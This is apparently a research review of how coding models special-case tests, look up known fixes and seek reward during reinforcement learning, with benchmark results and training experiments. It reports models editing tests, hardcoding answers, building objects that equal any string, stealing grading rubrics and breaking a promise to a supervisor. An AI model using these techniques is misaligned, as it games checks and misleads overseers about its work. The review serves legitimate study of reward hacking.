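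To spread during training, a shortcut therefore has to pass more often than honest work and apply to many tasks. An analysis of Qwen-Turbo's attempts on its training tasks is consistent with this. The model passed 60.0% of the time overall, and 72.3% of the time when it retrieved an existing solution, which it did in 4.3% of attempts. It fitted the patch to the visible tests, the behaviour closest to exploiting weak coverage, in 30.0% of attempts, but only 51.6% of those passed. These are correlations, and an agent may fall back on the visible tests when it is already stuck.

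Even a shortcut that works on every task and is always rewarded may not spread if the policy never tries it, as happened with six of the eight models in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles. The explanation based on shared shortcuts is therefore plausible but incomplete, and nobody has tested it directly on code. An experiment could weaken the same test suites in two ways, either by removing different kinds of test from each task or by removing the same kind from every task, such as all tests of very large inputs. Both versions would accept the same share of the untrained model's wrong programs. If reusing a shortcut across tasks matters, false positives should grow faster in the second version, especially where the untested requirement is hard to meet.

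### Learning to aim at the grader

Task-specific gaps could still increase the overall share of wrong code that passes if a policy learned to work out what the grader rewards in each case. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a tendency of this kind, called reward-seeking, in models saved at different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

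*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes what a model believes about its grader. The researchers make two copies of the model and train each further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. If the two copies then write different code, each following its own grader, the model is giving the grader's preferences more weight than the users'. Using opposed sets helps rule out the possibility that the model uses a style simply because the documents mention it.

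Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 favored the grader over both users and developers more strongly than earlier versions did, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, or either of them against a fictional regulation.

A second test measured whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the change came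 from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty.

These results concern what a model does when it believes it knows the grader's preferences. In ordinary training the tests are hidden, so a policy would have to guess what they leave out. A model can also cheat without this reasoning. A summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit. The researchers find that the two tendencies can occur together. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the two copies differed by 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

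The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The o3 result comes from a single training run, so the two findings don't show which features of training produce reward-seeking.

Training on more varied tasks may increase the share of wrong code that passes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, spreading training over more varied tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward. As the tasks become more varied, a narrow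 trick has fewer chances to earn reward, while a general strategy has as many as before. *Physics of RL* supports the same argument with a toy model, in which the variety needed for reward-seeking to take over is related to its starting frequency by roughly a power law. In both arguments, variety gives reward-seeking an advantage only if working out what one grader rewards makes a model better at working out what another rewards.

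The MBPP result may not extend to large collections of repository tasks. The 250 MBPP exercises were short and all of one type, and they gave a model little reason to think about the grader. Large collections of repository tasks are more varied and give a model more reason to think about the grader, and their test suites have gaps that would take some reasoning to find.

Learning to cheat can also affect a model's behaviour outside coding. Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those in training, as they come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduces the effect but does not reliably remove it.

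Zhang points out that ordinary false positives lack the element of cheating that seems to drive this effect, though the MBPP experiment did not test whether they can also cause it. A program that fails to handle negative numbers doesn't resemble deception, but the SWE-smith patch that detected the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table comes much closer. Both kinds of code enter the training data by passing the tests.

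## Whether more capable models special-case tests more often

For a model to submit special-cased code, the task must offer an opportunity, such as visible tests or a predictable gap in hidden ones. The model must also be able to find a wrong program that passes, and it must submit that program instead of working on honestly or reporting that it is stuck. The overall rate is a product of these factors:

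rate = share of tasks with an opportunity × share of those where the model finds a wrong passing program × share of those finds that it submits

More capable models should find more wrong programs that pass the tests, as the stronger attacker in Rajan's audit did, but they may submit fewer of them. Suppose every task has tests that a wrong program can pass. An older model that finds such a program on 40% of tasks and submits half of those it finds would submit one on 20% of tasks. A newer model that finds one on 90% of tasks but submits only 5% of those it finds would submit one on 4.5% of tasks. Most published figures give only this overall rate for one set of tasks, so they don't show whether models differ in how often they find these programs or how often they submit the ones they find.

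Models that are good at finding exploits don't always use them unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen 3 models were much better than Llama models at finding exploits when asked to. But during reinforcement learning, the Qwen models learned to exploit tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to search for exploits.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

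*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by giving models coding tasks whose tests cannot be passed honestly. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, and a language model altered their tests to conflict with the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, one exercise asks how many whole numbers in a range meet certain conditions, and the altered test expects 3 instead of the correct 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a copy expects a different answer, so no ordinary program can pass both.

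Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the gold patch and the unchanged code fail the altered tests. They told the models to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to modify the tests, so any pass violates the instructions. The models could still read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times with feedback on failures.

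GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. It passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more. Claude models were an exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

These rates reflect both a model's tendency to cheat and its ability to do so, because satisfying two contradictory tests can take considerable skill. In one Django task, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects compare equal to any string, so they matched both required values. A weaker model that tried the same trick and failed would count as not cheating.

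The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. A training pipeline can block that by restoring the original test files before grading. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the altered test, which restoring the files would not prevent.

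Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompt mattered less on SWE-bench, where loosening it raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. When models could flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, but Opus 4.1's fell much less.

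Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, although it also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks. This result is encouraging because training usually hides the tests too, but the experiment's design partly guarantees it, since a model has little chance of guessing an arbitrary wrong answer it has never seen. A model is much more likely to guess that hidden tests for a new feature leave out unusual inputs.

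### Newer models on contradictory tests

Ozer and Nti (2026) applied the same idea to 2026 models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. For instance, the palindrome task says to ignore case and punctuation, but one test expects the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They counted an attempt as cheating if the model edited the tests or if its program passed the contradictory test.

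| Model | Cheating attempts, out of 120 | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

All seven models could surely have special-cased a palindrome test, so differences in ability can hardly explain why their special-casing rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The models differed in what they chose to submit. In a search task, Gemini kept a correct algorithm but added a line that returned the test's incorrect expected answer for the exact list it used.

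Ozer and Nti's instructions were less clear than those in ImpossibleBench. They told the models to follow the description, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added that the description takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts. Some of the original cheating may therefore have been a choice between incompatible instructions, especially for Kimi K3, which usually explained what it had done. In training, however, an automatic test gives the same reward whether or not the model admits to the special case.

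Clear instructions don't always stop a model from reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the research institute MIRI, reproduces a 2025 METR experiment in which a model reward-hacked in 80% of attempts. The rate was 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and still 80% with the instruction "Please do not cheat".

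### Special-casing when an honest solution exists

A model can pass contradictory tests only by cheating, but most training tasks have a correct solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) therefore measured cheating on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all solvable. Each agent could read and edit everything in its working folder, which contained the problem, a solution file, some of the tests and the script that runs them.

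The benchmark uses several methods to detect cheating:

- About 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, stay hidden. A program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one is suspect.
- A check of the test files flags any edit or deletion.
- A language model reads the problem and the final code, and classifies the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack or a "heuristic" that works only for some inputs.
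- A person reviews the flagged cases.

The hidden tests were a rough guide to reward hacking. Of 14 programs that passed only the visible tests, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as a judge missed no known reward hack or heuristic and raised one false alarm, but it was tested on only 12 positive cases across all the problems.

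Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. The table shows the number of programs of each kind on these nine problems and on the other 145.

| Agent | Hardcoded answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristics, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
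| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Models rarely special-cased tests when an honest solution existed, but often did when the tests ruled out correct programs. Test suites that are too strict may therefore encourage special-casing, in addition to withholding rewards from correct code.

The heuristics are more relevant to training on hidden tests. One kind solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for large ones, because 0 is often the right answer. A model can write such a program without seeing the tests. Most of Sonnet 4's heuristics failed, but three passed every visible and hidden test, so they would have earned a full reward.

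Gabor and colleagues later added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and ran all the models with the same tools. They found no significant trend in the cheating rate over time across developers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems cheated less often. They caution that these models may instead cheat on harder problems that the benchmark doesn't contain, since there is less reason to cheat on problems a model can solve.

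### Published figures for successive models

Anthropic's figures also fall from one model to the next, but only where the test stayed the same. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with Anthropic's reports on Claude. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's report on testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives later rates. METR's measurements cover models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

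| Model | Test | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's coding tasks prone to reward hacking | 5% by hidden tests, 14% by a classifier |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same tasks | 1% by either method |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% with a prompt against hacking |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with the prompt |
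| GPT-5 | METR's research and software tasks | 2.3% (18 of 789 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of METR's MirrorCode | About 80% of attempts |

The table's rates of 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable, because the models faced different tasks and Opus 4.6's had no honest solution. Opus 4.6's own rate was nearly twice as high on METR's tasks as on Anthropic's. The MirrorCode figure counts attempts to hack, whether or not they worked, and includes hacks other than special-casing. According to Rogero, METR found that models tried elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

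Cheating does not decline steadily across OpenAI's models in METR's results. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its software tasks. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

Where special-casing rates fell on a fixed test, the newer model was usually more capable, but it had also been trained differently, and a developer that has found cheating has good reason to train against it. The decline in Anthropic's rates therefore shows that a more capable model can cheat less, but not that greater capability caused the improvement.

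### A rise in looked-up fixes, then a fall

The steepest increases in 2026 came from models that looked up an existing fix. Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer, described one of these increases in June in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. The agent found that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix, usually from the merged change on the public web and less often from the repository's own history.

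Jain then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the drop grew with each Claude release but not between the two GPT models.

| Model and effort setting | Normal score | Restricted score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
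| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

The drop in score understates how often a model looks up the fix. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points, or about 16% of its passes, although it had retrieved the fix in 63% of them. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without the fix, so inability alone doesn't explain why it looked.

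A looked-up fix may be correct, as in the Qwen Team's runs, so these figures don't measure how often models special-case tests or how often false positives occur. Jain describes only occasional cases close to special-casing, such as an agent that obtained the hidden tests and hardcoded the error message they checked for.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, by Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, covers more models and distinguishes cheating from weak tests. It calls a pass "unearned" if the work doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to measure. An unearned pass counts as a "violation" only if the record shows how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. Language models made these judgments on 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts. They agreed on 31, and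 the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31.

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same developer on SWE-bench Pro tasks that the models had passed. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt was one.

| Developer | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
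| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Part of the drop in the cheating rate comes from counting only passed tasks. A model that stops looking up an answer may fail the task instead, and the task is then no longer counted. Fable 5.1 failed 13 tasks that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of them. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's cheating rate was 66.7%, so this effect explains only about seven points of the drop.

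Differences in access could explain more of the reduction. Most of it was in searches of repository history, and Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to that history or to the internet. They therefore do not attribute the reduction to better alignment. Differences in access could also explain the earlier rise, since a model can't copy a fix that isn't available to it.

The two newest models also rarely tried to find the existing fix in another study. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a cheating benchmark built at the Center for AI Safety, has one category based on repository tasks. GPT-6 Astra looked for the fix on none of these tasks and Fable 5.1 on 10%, compared with 53% for Kimi K3 and 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also never looked for it.

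A low cheating rate in one category is weak evidence of a low rate in the others. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the fix in the repository tasks, but it cheated in every attempt at the benchmark's creative writing task, where the files lead to another candidate's story. Changing the software that connects a model to its tools can affect the rate as much as changing the model. For Muse Spark 1.3, the average rate rose from 41.6% with its developer's own software to 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

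CheatBench also measures ability and tendency separately, which is rare, though only on tasks other than coding. Phan and colleagues planted clues that led to a forbidden answer and recorded whether each model found the clue (ability) and whether it then cheated (tendency). Three newer models found more clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and they acted on a larger share of the clues they found.

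Cheating rates in *ProgramBench* (2026) don't consistently track capability either. The benchmark asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and one experiment gave them internet access but forbade cheating. Model judges flagged cheating, mostly looking up source code, on 1% of tasks for the small GPT-5 mini and on 20–36% for three stronger models. But the rate was 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21% for the larger Opus 4.6.

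### Harder tasks and longer programs

Difficulty has opposite effects in two of the studies. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models 20 challenging tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with the later history removed, the network blocked and the files read-only. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks.

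The difference may come from whether honest work can succeed. Gui's result fits the earlier point that shortcuts are most attractive when honest attempts rarely succeed. In ImpossibleBench, honest work fails at every difficulty, so an easier task mainly makes cheating easier. Training tasks are more like Gui's. As models improve, developers replace tasks that have become easy with harder ones, which could keep the cheating rate from falling even if each new model cheats less on any given task.

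Longer tasks also offer more chances to cheat. According to *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take agents hours, several attempted exploits took more than 30 steps, and cheating attempts used only 5–45% as many tokens (units of text) as honest work on the same task. On 15 of the 20 tasks audited, at least one agent tried to cheat. No exploit earned a reward, so a well-protected grader may prevent false rewards even when there are many chances to cheat.

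*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how the length of a program affects the gap between passing tests and working properly. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features in ways the description already requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query.

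gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

According to the abstract, this gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed analysis puts the growth at about 27 points, measured at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also rises with size, but the 27-point figure does not describe a typical run.

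The size of the gap doesn't measure how often models special-case tests. Zhao and colleagues found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare, although they call the whole gap reward hacking. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't use columns produced by a join. This is an honest mistake in the sense used so far, although it would earn a full reward from the visible tests.

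In one extreme case of deliberate exploitation, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

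More capable models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, the opposite of the general pattern in ImpossibleBench. These findings are compatible because the two benchmarks mostly measure different errors. In SpecBench, all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger ones more often built programs whose parts worked together. Greater capability can therefore reduce honest false positives while making special-casing easier.

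### Whether there is a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a measurement from a quantity such as computing power or model size, and still holds for models outside the original data. To find one for special-casing, researchers would have to vary that quantity while keeping the tasks, tests, instructions, tools and number of attempts fixed. They would also have to count special-casing separately from fixes the model looked up and ordinary mistakes, and then predict the rate for a model not used to fit the formula.

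More capable models do not consistently special-case tests more often. Auditors found no violations by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro, although extending the trend from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted cheating on most tasks. EvilGenie shows no clear trend over time, and cheating rates in ImpossibleBench move in different directions for different developers.

Models that differ in capability usually differ in other ways too. Newer models may have had more reinforcement learning, which can itself increase cheating. Zhao and colleagues report that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, found exploit rates of 0.6% without such training and 13.9% with it. That result doesn't depend on impossible tasks, because the benchmark measures whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. A trend across released models could reflect reinforcement learning, later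 training against cheating, or greater ability.

SpecBench comes closest to a scaling law because it reports a slope for the gap against code size. But code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and the many runs cover just 30 tasks. The longer tasks are also different kinds of program from the shorter ones, such as a kernel rather than a parser. The slope can't continue indefinitely, because the gap can't exceed 100 points, and the worst run on a task of over 25,000 lines had already reached that limit.

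A better experiment would lengthen one task in stages, for example by adding features to a database, and give every stage to several models from one developer. In half of the runs, the researchers would ask the model for an incorrect program that passes the tests, to measure its ability to find one. In the other half, they would ask only for a working database and measure how often the model special-cases the tests unprompted.

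## Whether better tests train better models

If weak tests limit what a policy learns, training on the same tasks with stronger tests should produce a better model. On contest problems, stronger tests raised scores by two to three points in most of the comparisons described earlier. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also found that models trained with tests that caught more faulty programs scored higher on LiveCodeBench. On the short exercises in Zhang's MBPP experiment, the difference was too small to detect.

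We can't infer much from either result about agents that work in repositories, where issues leave out more details and tests are harder to write. In a survey covering work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the tests that grade agents but no studies of how errors in those tests affect training. Two teams published such studies in the next two months. One found a clear gain from stronger tests. The other detected no gain from stronger tests but found one from removing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes.

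### Stronger tests on identical tasks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, started with 21,099 tasks from three public training collections: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*) The usual admission check left 17,861 tasks. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B then wrote two kinds of patch for these tasks and graded them with the same program that computes the reward in training:

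- wrong patches that a competent programmer might write after reading only the issue
- correct patches that solve the problem differently from the gold patch

The tests accepted a plausible wrong patch on 5,351 tasks (30.0%). The true share is probably higher, since the agent may have missed some wrong patches that would pass.

Some of the gaps were large. To resolve one issue in Amaranth, a library for designing hardware, a patch had to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. A patch that kept the old class and added the line `EnumType = EnumMeta` passed all 20 tests. Another issue, in the image library Pillow, was that inverting a black-and-white image raised an error. The only test that decided the reward called the function without checking its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged received the full reward.

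The same model then strengthened the tests for these 5,351 tasks. Each new suite had to accept the gold patch and reject the old code. The model's instructions allowed only checks that follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The model produced acceptable suites for 4,909 tasks, typically by adding about 30 lines of test code, and 4,889 of them were usable for training.

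Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on these 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones, and kept everything else the same. On 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1% after 200 updates. The model trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 updates, and it was behind at every checkpoint they compared. Its best score was still about eight points above the untrained model's 47.4%, even though every task in its training set had tests that seemed to accept a wrong patch.

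During training, the model with the weaker tests appeared to be learning faster. The training program retired a task once all eight attempts at it passed. By update 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests and 29.0% of those with strengthened tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false successes. The retirement rule may also have added to the harm, because a task retired after the model passed it with wrong patches never came up again. Weak tests would do less of this damage in a run that keeps all its tasks.

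The 3.6-point gain is uncertain. Most comparisons in the study were single runs, and repeated runs of one training recipe differed by about two points. The team also didn't check before training that each new suite rejected a wrong patch that the old one had accepted. It added that check later, on only 20 tasks.

The comparison also used only SWE-bench Verified, and gains on that benchmark did not always carry over to others. In a separate pair of runs, a model trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed the agent's audit scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.0% for a model trained on unedited R2E-Gym tasks. Both scored 38.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro. On its repaired second version, the model trained on audited tasks scored 59.7% and the other scored 60.5%. The two runs also differed in some other settings.

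### An audit that runs every suspected error

Zhang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Gym. To find false positives, they sampled eight attempts per task from Qwen3.5-9B and collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged each patch without seeing the gold patch or the hidden tests. If either model judged a patch wrong, it wrote a script to expose the fault.

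A patch counted as a false positive only if both models labeled it incorrect and a script provided a counterexample. The script had to give the same output on the old code and the gold patch but a different output on the model's patch. In one task from pandas, a data-analysis library, the patch passed every test but ignored an option called `into`.

By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. The rule only finds patches that break working behavior. It misses incomplete fixes, because the old code and the gold patch give different outputs on whatever the patch failed to fix. Some of the patches counted as wrong may also be acceptable. When two of the researchers checked 15 of them without knowing the verdicts, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

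The two models looked for false negatives by examining every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If a check seemed to require something that neither the issue nor the repository specified, an agent wrote a reasonable fix that differed on that point and ran the tests on it. Such a fix failed the tests on 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). The team repaired 184 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and removed the other flawed ones.

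### Why pass-rate filters keep the harmful errors

Developers often drop tasks that the policy never solves, which looks like a good way to remove faulty tests. In a sample of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

But GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, so the faulty tests on never-solved tasks wasted computing power but did not reinforce wrong behavior. The errors that affected training were on tasks the policy sometimes solved, which a pass-rate filter keeps. The table shows what happened to the tasks with faulty tests in three training runs.

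| Tasks whose tests reject correct fixes | Share of all tasks | Share of groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 57 never solved before training | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| 85 sometimes solved before training | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups through which faulty tasks influenced the policy.

One of the surviving tasks, also from pandas, asked for a warning when someone passes a certain kind of input. The issue gave no wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the expected sentence passed. Four others failed only because of their wording. The update therefore reinforced recalling or guessing the sentence, not adding the warning.

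Pass-rate filters are no better at removing false positives, because a wrong patch that passes raises the task's pass rate. The filter cannot distinguish a task that the policy passes only with wrong patches from a hard task with sound tests.

### What each repair gained

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs of 80 updates per set. Two of the sets, the original and the audited, were closely matched in difficulty. For a third, the team applied a pass-rate filter to the original tasks and replaced the never-solved ones. For the fourth, it added tests against false positives to 143 of the audited tasks. The table gives the average score on held-out tasks and the standard deviation across the three runs.

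| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-bench Pro V2, 638 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 |
| Original with pass-rate filter | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 |
| Audited | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 |
| Audited, with stronger tests on 143 tasks | 62.6% ± 1.0 | 57.3% ± 3.7 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. The scores of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but all three audited runs had higher averages across the two than any of the three original runs. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so most of the gain came from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. The pass-rate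 filter gave no such gain.

The difference appeared late in training. On 100 other tasks that the team used to choose checkpoints, models trained on the original and audited tasks scored similarly until update 40. By update 80, those trained on the original tasks had fallen from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%, while those trained on the audited tasks finished at 53.0%.

This is worse than the delay that false negatives caused in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, where the policy could learn to avoid a single rule. The difference may arise because each repository task has a different unstated requirement, though the original and audited sets also contained partly different tasks.

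Strengthening the tests on 143 tasks changed the scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, both well within the variation between runs. The 1.1-point gain, on SWE-bench Pro, comes from a single run that scored 61.6%. The other two runs averaged about 55.3%, slightly below the average for the audited set without the extra tests.

The team also checked whether the policy had adapted to the new tests. Average reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with the new tests. But when the researchers used them to regrade patches from two runs that had trained without them, the reward fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. They estimate that training with the new tests raised the policy's pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points. Most of the drop in reward therefore came from stricter grading of much the same behaviour.

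Wrong passes did not become more common in the runs without the new tests either. The new tests would have rejected about 19% of the passing patches on these tasks throughout training. This agrees with the flat rates on MBPP, although 80 updates is a short run.

### Why the two experiments disagree about stronger tests

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
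| Tasks with strengthened tests | All 4,889 | 143 of 512 |
| Faults the new tests target | Shortcuts and partial fixes | Working features that a patch breaks |
| Length of training | Up to 350 updates | 80 updates |
| Runs per test suite | Mostly one | Three |
| Gain from stronger tests | 3.6 points | −0.1 and +1.1 points |

Coverage is probably the main reason the results differ. In a sample of passing patches from training, Zhang and colleagues' new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives, and about half of the false positives were on tasks with no new tests. If the gain is proportional to the share of tasks strengthened, a gain of 3.6 points on a fully strengthened set would shrink to about one point with only 143 of 512 tasks strengthened. Three runs per set are too few to detect a difference that small, so the two results are compatible.

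The 143 tasks also leave out some of the worst cases. To avoid tests that are too strict, the team kept a new test only if it accepted every passing patch that hadn't been identified as a false positive. The team also required at least one such patch besides the gold patch. Another 81 tasks had known false positives but got no new tests, most often because every passing patch the model had written was wrong. On such tasks, the reward can reinforce only wrong code, so stronger tests might have helped most there.

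The kind of fault the tests target may also matter. Liu and colleagues strengthened tests that had accepted patches that didn't resolve the issue. A policy rewarded for such patches may learn to stop at partial fixes, which could hurt its performance on many tasks. Breaking an unrelated option in pandas is more likely to be a mistake specific to one task. The difference in model size could also contribute, but neither team repeated its test-strengthening comparison with a second model.

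### How weak benchmark tests can hide a benefit

Both teams measured success with benchmarks whose own tests accept wrong patches. Suppose two models each pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks. If 20% of the first model's passes are wrong, it has solved only 48% of the tasks. If stronger training tests have cut that share to 10% for the second model, it has solved 54%. Their equal scores hide an improvement of six percentage points.

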